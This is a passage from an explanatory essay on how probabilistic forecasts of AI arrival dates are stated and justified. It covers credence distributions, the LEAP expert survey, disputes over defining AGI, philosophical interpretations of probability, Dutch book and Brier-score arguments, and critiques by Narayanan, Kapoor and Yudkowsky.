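# How probabilistic forecasts of AI timelines are justified, and what stated reasons contribute

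## What does a forecast of AI timelines say?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. Most such forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, though forecasters define the term in different ways and the date depends heavily on the definition. Academics, heads of AI companies and users of public forecasting sites all publish timelines, and the dates have moved a long way in a few years. On Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, the central estimate for AGI went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Those figures come from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. (Language models drafted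 most of the review's text; its human authors directed, checked and revised it.)

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, so many forecasters attach a probability to each date instead.

### Credences and dates

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone whose credence in "AGI will exist by the end of 2035" is 0.4 thinks the claim is somewhat more likely to be false than true.

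A forecaster's credences that AGI will arrive by the end of each future year make up a distribution over dates. If F(t) is the credence for year t, then F plotted against the year is the cumulative curve. F can never fall as t grows, because any future in which AGI arrives by 2030 is also one in which it arrives by 2040. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance to AGI never arriving, the curve levels off at 0.9 instead of 1. The chance that AGI arrives in year t is F(t) − F(t−1), and a plot of these chances usually looks like a hump with a long tail to the right.

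Forecasters commonly summarise such a distribution in three ways. The median date is the year in which F reaches 0.5, so arrival by then is as likely as not. The mode is the year in which F rises most. Percentiles generalise the median. F reaches 0.1 at the 10th percentile and 0.9 at the 90th, and the years between them form an 80% interval. Forecasters rarely quote a mean date, which is not finite if the forecast gives any probability to "never".

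These summaries can differ widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known advocate of short timelines. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His mode is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

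Ord also divides the curve into American presidential terms, which gives 28% for the present term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. The most likely single year falls in the present term, but the most likely term is the next one, because the mode, unlike the median, depends on how finely time is divided. The curve also has to change as time passes, even if nothing happens. If the present term ends without such a system and Kokotajlo learns nothing else of relevance, his chance for the next term rises from 35% to 35/72, or about 49%.

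Someone who says "AGI in 2035" may mean that 2035 is the most likely single year, which is compatible with thinking that AGI will probably not have arrived by then. They could also mean that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2035, or that it is almost certain to arrive by then. The year might also come from an illustrative story. According to Ord, by the time Kokotajlo and his colleagues were writing *AI 2027*, 2027 was no longer Kokotajlo's median and had become an early scenario.

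Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He may have meant that those two years held more than half of his probability, or only that they held more than any other pair of years. A month later he wrote that systems he described somewhat differently would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", which is much closer to a high percentile. Ord writes that academics may hope people take a named year as a median, but that most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened.

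### A worked example

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey it ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The respondents included members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which brings together AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which this will happen if it does.

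The median expert put the probability that the panel will come to agree at 80%. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A heading in the institute's post gives the 2050 median without this condition, so a hasty reader could mistakenly conclude that experts see even odds of AGI by mid-century.

The dates are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, which has an 80% probability. Reading the figures as a single person's view therefore means multiplying the probability attached to each date by 0.8.

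| Date | Chance by then, if the panel agrees before 2100 | Chance by then, outright |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The chance by 2050 is about 40%. It reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, and linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. The superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their chance by 2047 is half of that, or about 40%.

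But perhaps no single person holds this view, because the 80% and 2050 are median answers to separate questions and may have come from different people. In an imaginary panel of three, Ann gives a 95% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. Bea answers 80% and 90%, and Carl answers 40% and 20%. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three people's own chances of agreement by 2050 are 47.5%, 72% and 8%, with a median of 47.5%. If the three pairs were instead 95% and 20%, 80% and 90%, and 60% and 50%, the median answers would be the same, but the median chance for 2050 would be 30%. So 40% is an approximation, and calculating the panel's true median for 2050 requires the individual answers.

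The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attributed roughly half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to individual experts' uncertainty and roughly half to disagreement among experts.

### The target

A probability distribution over dates needs a specified event. In the panel's question, the event is strictly a majority verdict. That makes the question easier to settle, since somebody can poll the panel in 2050, but it adds uncertainty about whether the panel will judge correctly. Suppose an expert gives 70% to AGI before 2100, is sure that the panel would recognise it, and thinks that without AGI there is still a one-in-three chance that the panel would declare it by mistake. That expert should answer 80% (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3).

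The institute told the panel to count a system as AGI if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times the equivalent human labor to run, and outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. This standard is demanding, but its wording is inconsistent. A footnote in the same post describes the target as surpassing *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

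Sarma and colleagues list eight families of definition, among them doing most economically valuable work, matching the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, automating AI research, and changing the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Survey answers can move by decades when the definition changes. Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that forecasters tend to run together:

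- **Capability:** a system with the ability exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** widely used products or workflows include the ability.
- **Social effect:** the ability begins to change productivity, labor markets or national security on a measurable scale.

The gaps between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after firms began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the old gaps may be a poor guide to AI. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The panel's definition falls between capability and deployment. It excludes a system kept in a laboratory or one that costs twenty times a human's wage, but it could include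 a product on sale before many people had bought it. Ord's own median of 2038 is for AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress, so it is not directly comparable with the panel's 2050.

People can disagree about whether to call a system "AGI" even when they can examine it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not formally claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. That weekend Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that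 AGI had arrived with Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so.

Huang offered no definition of AGI, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), and Marcus held that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions. Huang had also announced AGI six months earlier, in March, that time by a specific test. Fortune (2026) reported that the podcast host Lex Fridman asked him how soon AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and Huang replied that AGI by that test had been achieved.

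Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* reports two other objections to OpenAI's claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities, and was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought that no definition of AGI was stable enough to judge by. Passing enough tests could answer Walsh's objection but not Johnson's, which is about the term itself.

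The benchmark scores did not settle whether Astra is AGI either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% under the standard set-up, which removes that memory. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* that it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Astra also scored 41.4% on a test of multi-step business workflows. Those workflows are not the tasks in the LEAP definition, but this score makes it hard to believe that Astra beats strong professionals at nine-tenths of their work in every desk job. Such evidence can help judge a forecast if AGI was defined in advance, but a forecaster who had given 30% to "AGI by the end of 2026" without a definition could not find out whether the event had occurred.

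Ord still sees some use for the term "AGI". He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside it, but once the mist thickens around them they cannot say at which step they entered. The comparison seems right for planning decades ahead. It works less well for anyone whose median forecast is 2030, because the period when it is unclear whether AGI has arrived may be a large share of the time remaining.

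### Three things called justification

Even when a forecaster has specified the target and published a probability curve, calling the curve *justified* can mean several things. People who argue about timelines often switch between these meanings.

The grounds for a distribution's shape are the evidence and arguments that favor it over other distributions. They should explain, for example, why the median is 2030 and not 2045, and why the tail runs past 2100. Ord argues for a wide distribution because well-informed people disagree, and because many of them hold wide distributions themselves. These are decent reasons for a wide distribution, but they do much less to support a particular median. Someone could accept both and still hold a median ten years earlier or later than his.

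The reliability of a forecaster or method does not depend on the argument behind a particular number. Forecasters show reliability by being well calibrated, meaning that, for example, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus has a good calibration record on questions that have already closed. They add that skill on short-range questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and that experts cannot have a record of forecasting AGI because it has never arrived.

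Some forecasts give reasons that a reader can inspect. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo belongs to, is a quantitative model with published assumptions. The group declines to rely on expert opinion because, it argues, experts are nowhere near a consensus and most do not seem to have thought much about AGI. It also discloses that improvements to the model since April 2025 had moved its median for full automation of coding by roughly three to five years, and that this changed its views more than the new data did. A median alone would have hidden how much the date depends on modeling choices.

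A forecast can have any one of these without the others. A superforecaster with an excellent record may answer "2047" without explaining why. A modeller may state every assumption even though the most important one is a guess. Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of the panel's written rationales, but these record only the reasons participants gave, which may not be the ones that produced their forecasts.

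Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The shared evidence therefore does not determine a forecast by itself, and each forecaster must be adding something, whether good judgment, temperament or noise. If an expert spends three pages setting out trends, bottlenecks and historical parallels and then writes "40% by 2050", what does a reader who has followed the argument learn from the number?

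## What can a probability mean for an event that happens only once?

Whether or not AGI arrives by 2050, the outcome can't show that an expert's forecast of "40% by 2050" was the wrong number. The same is true of 30% or 60%. So before asking what a reader learns from the 40%, it helps to know what would make it right, and philosophers still disagree about that. Some think a probability is a fact about how often things happen. Others think it is a person's state of mind, or a measure of how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

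### Counting cases

The frequency view defines the probability of an attribute in a reference class (the set of cases one counts) as the share of the class that has the attribute. John Venn, writing in the 19th century about the share of boys among newborns, concluded that "probability is nothing but that proportion". This view fits births, dice and insurance, but it works poorly when the class has only one member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin that is tossed exactly once. The coin lands heads in all of its tosses or in none, so its probability of heads must be 1 or 0, whatever its bias. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so its probability of arriving by 2050 would also have to be 1 or 0, and a forecast of 40% would be wrong whether or not AGI arrived by then.

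Richard von Mises instead defined probability as the limit that a frequency approaches in an endless sequence of trials, and he accepted that probability so defined does not apply to single cases. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". A strict follower of von Mises would say the same of the expert's 40%. But his definition excludes more than he admitted, because every sequence of deaths anyone will observe is finite. The phrase would therefore have no meaning for a million people either, and life insurers could not use it.

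It is also hard to say which events are one-offs. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among men, non-smokers or philosophy professors, and a detailed enough description fits only him. Scott Alexander's blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) uses the examples of Joe Biden winning the 2024 election and a landing on Mars before 2050. Neither could happen twice, yet people discuss how likely such events are and seem to understand one another. Rejecting probabilities for unrepeatable events would also rule out probabilistic election forecasts. Past cases resemble the next one more closely for elections than for AGI, but that is a difference of degree.

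### Pricing a ticket

On the subjective view, the 40% is a fact about the expert. Frank Ramsey worked out this view in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed it later. De Finetti defined credence, or degree of belief, by a price. For a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050, the expert's credence is 0.4 if she would be equally happy to buy or sell the ticket at $0.40.

Ramsey and Savage started from preferences in general. Suppose an investor cannot choose between a safe project worth 40 to her and a risky one worth 100 if AGI arrives by 2035 and nothing otherwise. Her credence in AGI by 2035 is then 40/100, or 0.4. In general, if she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if X is true and C if it is false, then

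P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is the value, or utility, that she puts on each outcome. Ramsey showed how to recover the utilities from her preferences as well, so nobody has to ask her for them.

The usual argument that such numbers should obey the rules of probability is a betting argument, known as the Dutch book argument. If someone pays $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and $0.70 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't, she has spent $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses $0.10 whatever happens. If she had instead been willing to sell the tickets for $0.40 and $0.50, a bookmaker could have bought both from her for $0.90 and collected $1, and she would again have lost $0.10.

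The same trick explains why a cumulative curve can never fall. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to AGI by 2030 but only 40% to AGI by 2035. A bookmaker sells her the 2030 ticket for $0.50 and buys the 2035 ticket from her for $0.40, which leaves her $0.10 down. If AGI arrives by 2030, both tickets pay and the payouts cancel, and if it arrives after 2035 or never, neither pays. If it arrives in between, she owes the bookmaker another $1.

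Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955. If someone's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee her a loss. Philosophers call such prices, and the credences behind them, coherent.

The argument has well-known gaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out. She can refuse to bet, or never meet a clever bookmaker. Nor does incoherence always cost money. A careless bookmaker who bought both tickets from her for $1.10 would hand her a certain *gain* of $0.10, and the philosopher Alan Hájek has used such cases to build a mirror-image "Czech book" argument for being incoherent. (He also shows that the original survives if people accept favorable bets as well as merely fair ones.)

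Ramsey's reading seems better. He wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were offered to her. Holding both tickets is the same as holding a dollar, but she prices the pair at $1.10, so she has put two values on the same thing even if she never loses money.

AGI raises a further problem because it might change what money is worth. Suppose someone's credence in AGI by 2035 is 0.4, and she expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her if it arrives. Leaving interest aside, she should pay only $0.20 for a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, and $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. The prices add up to $0.80 instead of $1, which looks incoherent even though her credences of 40% and 60% are coherent. Philosophers avoid this problem by stating the stakes in utility instead of dollars. A betting market can't do that, so its prices for distant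 AI events are not straightforwardly anyone's credences.

Even without these problems, the betting argument barely constrains what probability someone can give to AGI. Someone who gives 10% to AGI by 2035 and 90% to its absence is coherent, and so is someone who reverses those numbers. Subjectivists in de Finetti's tradition add the rule of conditionalization, under which a person who learns E should set her credence in X to her earlier credence in X given E. But two people can follow this rule and still disagree widely. Suppose both agree that some laboratory result is four times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not. When they learn of the result, the first should rise from 10% to about 31% and the second from 90% to about 97%, and this view supplies no further standard for choosing between them.

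### Whether the evidence fixes a number

Many people will feel that at least one of the two has misjudged the evidence. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, has a theory that supports this intuition. He holds that one can ask how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence without asking about frequencies or anyone's state of mind. The evidence may count strongly against a claim even if everybody irrationally believes it. On this view, the person at 90% could be wrong about the probability today even if AGI arrives in 2034.

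Williamson's evidential probability of a hypothesis h on evidence e is P(h | e), where P measures how plausible hypotheses are before any investigation. P is hard to find. An old proposal, the principle of indifference, gives equal probability to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart, but its answers depend on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a person knows only that AGI will need between 1 and 16 units of computing power, that one unit is available now, and that the supply doubles every ten years, so AGI will arrive within 40 years. Spreading the probability evenly over the years gives a 25% chance that AGI arrives in the first decade. Spreading it evenly over the units gives 1/15, or about 7%, because the supply grows only from one unit to two in that decade.

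This is a problem for Alexander's remark that someone with zero knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should answer 50%. The same reasoning gives AGI by 2035 a probability of 50% if the options are "by 2035" and "not by 2035", but a third if they are "by 2035", "2036 to 2065" and "later or never". His main point still holds, though. People balk at 50% because they know something about the question, and the probability is supposed to reflect what they know.

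Rudolf Carnap tried to replace indifference with a logic of evidence. In his later system, if there are k possible kinds of thing and *s*ⱼ of the first s items were of kind j, the probability that the next item is of kind j is (*s*ⱼ + λ/k)/(s + λ). The larger the parameter λ, the more evidence it takes to outweigh an even split. If there are three kinds and eight of the first ten items were of kind j, the probability is 69% with λ = 3 and 45% with λ = 30, and logic favors neither value of λ. Ramsey had already objected to a similar theory by John Maynard Keynes, saying that he could not perceive the logical relations Keynes described and that other people disagreed about them.

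Philosophers disagree about the Uniqueness Thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls it. Applied to credences, the thesis holds that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational. If two colleagues with the same data hold medians of 2032 and 2055, the thesis implies that at least one of them has misread the data. Permissivists, who reject the thesis, can accept that both are reasonable.

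Neither side has a procedure for computing the probability of AGI from the evidence, so nobody can win an argument about timelines by claiming to have the one rational number. But a person can know that a probability is too high without knowing the right one. Similarly, a detective may be sure that the fingerprints make the gardener a more likely culprit than the cook, but be unable to justify giving the gardener a probability of 0.83 rather than 0.79.

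### Scoring a forecaster

Although a single outcome cannot refute a 40% forecast, a forecaster's record over many outcomes can give evidence that her probabilities are unreliable. The simplest test of that record is calibration. About 40% of the claims to which she gave a 40% probability should have come true, and likewise for her other probabilities.

Calibration is not enough for accuracy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone with an umbrella. The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950, also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. For n forecasts it is

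B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Someone who gave 40% to AGI by 2035 will score 0.36 on that question if it arrives and 0.16 if it does not.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report what she actually believes. Suppose she believes 0.4 and reports r. Her expected penalty is

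0.4(1 − r)² + 0.6r² = (r − 0.4)² + 0.24,

which is lowest when r = 0.4. Shading the report to 0.1 or 0.7 would raise her expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.33. Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were just the distance between the report and the outcome, she would expect to lose 0.4 + 0.2r and would do best to say 0%, which she does not believe. A proper rule makes it pay to be honest, but it cannot make anyone well informed. The person who believes 90% also expects to do best by reporting 90%.

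The Brier score also yields an argument for coherence that doesn't involve bets. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) objected that the betting argument shows only that incoherence is imprudent, whereas the fault in incoherent beliefs should concern truth. He argued instead that incoherent credences are less accurate than they need to be, however the world turns out. The buyer of the two tickets, with credences of 0.40 and 0.70, is an example.

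| Credence in "AGI by 2035" | Credence in "not by 2035" | Brier score if AGI arrives by 2035 | Brier score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.4250 | 0.1250 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |

Taking 0.05 off each credence makes them add up to 1 and improves her score in both cases. To see why, we can plot the two credences as a point on a graph. The truth is at one of two corners, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between them. Moving from a point off the line to the nearest point on it brings her closer to both corners.

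Joyce proved a general version for every measure of accuracy that meets a list of conditions. Maher replied in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the conditions are implausible and that the proof fails without them. Later work has mostly avoided the dispute by assuming that accuracy measures are strictly proper scoring rules, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. In any version, neither of the last two rows of the table beats the other in both cases, so the accuracy argument, like the betting argument, gives no reason to reject either 10% or 90%.

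### Narayanan and Kapoor's challenge

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities in principle. But they object that the published probabilities of human extinction from AI are not well enough justified. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, nobody would act on it before seeing their evidence. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, burdens people who may not share its fears, and it owes them an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past frequencies, a theory from which the number follows, or her own judgment. They argue that all three fail for extinction.

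Critics of such forecasts treat the lack of past cases as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is tolerable. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Defenders of the forecasts reply that many of the gravest risks lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, and governments still have to judge whether the next crisis will turn nuclear.

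The objection is weaker for arrival dates. AGI has no precedent either, but it would be a technology, and forecasters have records of other technologies and earlier AI milestones to compare it with. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and they accept that skill at predicting past milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones.

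Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about theory applies almost unchanged to forecasts of AI timelines. Astronomers can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because physics connects the size of an impact to its frequency, and they have observed thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a failed attempt to do the same for AI is a method of forecasting timelines in which forecasters assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, then estimate how much computation the brain does. Both steps are much less certain than the physics of asteroids.

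Before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Alexander argued that several models usually fit a problem, so people need informal reasoning to decide how far to trust each. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, so any forecaster who allows for that possibility ends up guessing. They and Alexander disagree about how much a guess is worth when a model has informed it. Such a guess is surely worth something, but how much depends on the model.

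The remaining basis for a probability is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe subjective probabilities as feelings dressed up as numbers. They point to a 2022 tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. High estimates among the experts were at least a hundred times as high as the low estimates among the superforecasters. Alexander defends numbers partly because they are more precise than words. A space agency might plan differently for a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars, and "unlikely" covers both. That is a good reason to state a judgment as a number, but doing so does not improve the judgment.

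The hundredfold spread occurs mostly with very small probabilities. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that such an estimate can be wrong by several powers of ten. If one expert gives AGI by 2050 a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, they disagree badly, but only by a factor of four.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record in one area does not show whose judgment to trust in another, since success with elections would not make anyone believe a forecaster about aliens. They also argue that a record cannot be used to identify someone who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. With the Brier score, they calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would score better.

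The trillion figure depends on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000, which is still impractical. But about 50 shared questions would be enough if one forecaster's probabilities were 20 percentage points too high across the middle of the scale. Most credences about AGI by 2040 or 2050 lie in that middle range, so the rare-event problem mainly affects claims such as "a 1% chance by next year". Forecasts of AGI dates are still fully subject to the doubt about whether skill carries over from one kind of question to another, and to the long wait for answers.

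The usefulness of a date forecast depends on how the question defines the event. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, the Metaculus forecast for human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 was 96%, based on more than 1,300 forecasters. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

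### What makes a number better than arbitrary

Ramsey suggested judging a credence by the habit of forming opinions that produced it. This requires no unique rational answer, and it works for events that happen only once because the same habit produces many opinions. His example was a person who, on seeing a yellow toadstool, expects it to be unwholesome. The best credence for someone with that habit, he said, is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that really are unwholesome. AGI will arrive for the first time at most once, but the habits that lead a forecaster to put a 40% probability on its arrival by a given date also shape her forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or chip sales.

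Alexander makes much the same argument using Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. An oil trader who relied on their forecasts, such as a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, would do better over the years than one who used random numbers or always added five points to theirs. So their 17% carries information that an arbitrary figure such as 38% does not. Whether the same is true of a forecast for AGI by 2035 depends on how similar that question is to the ones the forecasters have been scored on, which is itself a matter of judgment.

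Any probability of AGI by 2035 is coherent on its own, but a forecaster's other beliefs also limit which ones she can coherently hold. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that present trends in AI continue until 2035, and puts the chance of AGI by then at 70% if they do and 10% if they do not. Her probability of AGI by 2035 must then be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 40%. The 40% would be arbitrary if she could replace it with 80% without changing any other belief. But to reach 80% while keeping the 50%, she would have to give AGI at least a 60% chance even if the trends stop, and more than 60% unless she were certain of AGI if they continue. Her three inputs may be guesses, but someone with relevant evidence can challenge each of them, and a few years of data will bear on the first.

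## Does a probability add anything to the reasons for it?

A forecaster who gets 40% from three inputs could publish the inputs and let readers work out the 40%, but people more often publish the 40% and leave out the inputs. Ben Landau-Taylor, of the research firm Bismarck Analysis, summed up the objection to this in the title of a March 2024 essay, *Probability Is Not a Substitute for Reasoning*. He also thinks AGI is a bad subject for bare numbers. In *The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting*, Schwarz, Phillips and colleagues (2024) quote an earlier piece in which he wrote that researchers have studied what makes pooled forecasts useful, and that predictions of AGI's arrival are "a very long way from fulfilling" the criteria.

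Nobody needs to hear a weather forecaster's reasons for saying "40%" if she has thousands of scored forecasts. When a forecaster has no such record, a stranger has little besides the stated reasons to judge the forecast by.

Alexander replied to the objection that a probability can hardly substitute for reasoning, since it is the output of reasoning. Suppose someone mentions that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, gives a 20% chance to a global catastrophe from AI. Alexander thinks this is the same kind of statement as "climatologists believe global warming is real". From either statement, the listener learns that an expert has arguments and found them convincing, though neither statement is itself an argument. Anyone who wants the arguments can read the expert's papers.

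That seems right, but the comparison with climatology makes expert forecasts of AI timelines look more informative than they are. Climatologists largely agree, so an outsider can infer from their belief which conclusion the arguments support. But AI experts give medians decades apart. Someone who hears that one expert gives 40% for 2035 and another gives 10% learns that both have arguments, and must still read them to decide between the forecasts.

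### Numbers that come from feelings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, raises a different objection. He accepts that the laws of probability govern rational belief, but he advises people, in most cases, not to turn a gut feeling into a number and then calculate with it. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that "numbers should come from numbers." A baseball player catches a fly ball without assigning a probability to each patch of grass, and would probably drop more balls if he tried. Yudkowsky thinks that other feelings of uncertainty may also work best when left as feelings. Someone who expresses a feeling as "one in a thousand" has no good reason to expect that such events will happen about once in a thousand times.

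His main example is an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers to show that it could not destroy the world. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the theory, model or calculations were wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying these gives at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world.

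Yudkowsky accepted that the physicists might be wrong, but he objected to the authority that the invented figures gave this idea. He also suspected that the speaker would have given the same figures whatever the physicists had published, since any further safety paper might have been wrong too. He thought it would have been better to debate a general rule banning experiments whose safety arguments are less than certain, because people would then consider past cases and what else the rule would forbid.

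His suspicion suggests a test for timeline forecasts. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2035 a 40% chance should be able to name a finding that would lower her estimate to 30% and another that would raise it to 50%. If she can't, it is hard to see what evidence the 40% depends on.

The coherence theorems don't answer Yudkowsky, because they concern what beliefs must be like, not how to arrive at them. *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory* (Davis, 2013) makes a similar point about automated reasoning and models of the mind. The theorems show that some probabilistic model exists for any reasoner who meets their conditions, but not that a useful one exists.

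Yudkowsky (2021) applied his view to AI timelines in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary debate that attacks forecasts based on the brain's computing power. He declined to translate his intuitions about when AGI would arrive into probabilities because he feared the probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions. He also warned that a long report full of alternative calculations and admissions of uncertainty tends to make readers trust its dates more. He suggested that people without special knowledge of the timing should look for policies that need no more than two years of warning.

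But he doesn't avoid probabilities altogether. In the same debate he says that the distributions in a 2020 report, whose median was 2050, are too long. That is a claim about probabilities, and since he gives no distribution of his own, a reader can't tell whether he means too long by five years or by twenty-five. He even recommends that people who have looked for a sharper model without finding one put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty, while remembering that it describes their own ignorance.

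The fly ball is also a poor comparison, because a fielder has chased thousands of balls and found out within seconds whether his instincts were right, but nobody has had that kind of practice with AGI. An unspoken feeling about whether AGI will arrive by 2035 may be no more reliable than a probability based on it, and it is much harder for others to criticise.

Some forecasters publish numbers with a warning that they are rough guesses. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls its own figures "butt-numbers" and says its author has almost no idea how much more understanding AGI requires. The warning is honest, and it addresses Yudkowsky's worry about false authority for anyone who reads the original. People who quote the figures elsewhere will probably leave it out.

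### Two forecasters at 50%

Even a carefully considered credence leaves out how the forecaster arrived at it. In online debates about AI risk, people have compared a credence to an average. If two people each report an average of seven, they may think they agree, even though one averaged her children's ages and the other his exam marks. They may then be more mistaken than before they spoke, when they knew that they knew nothing about each other's figures.

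Suppose that two forecasters, A and B, both give a 50% chance to AGI by 2035. A's forecast depends on whether scaling suffices, meaning that companies can reach AGI by training systems like today's with more computing power and data. She thinks this is as likely as not. If scaling suffices, she gives AGI by 2035 a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, she gives it 10%:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

B expects AGI to depend on new research ideas that may or may not come in time. He gives 50% whether or not scaling suffices.

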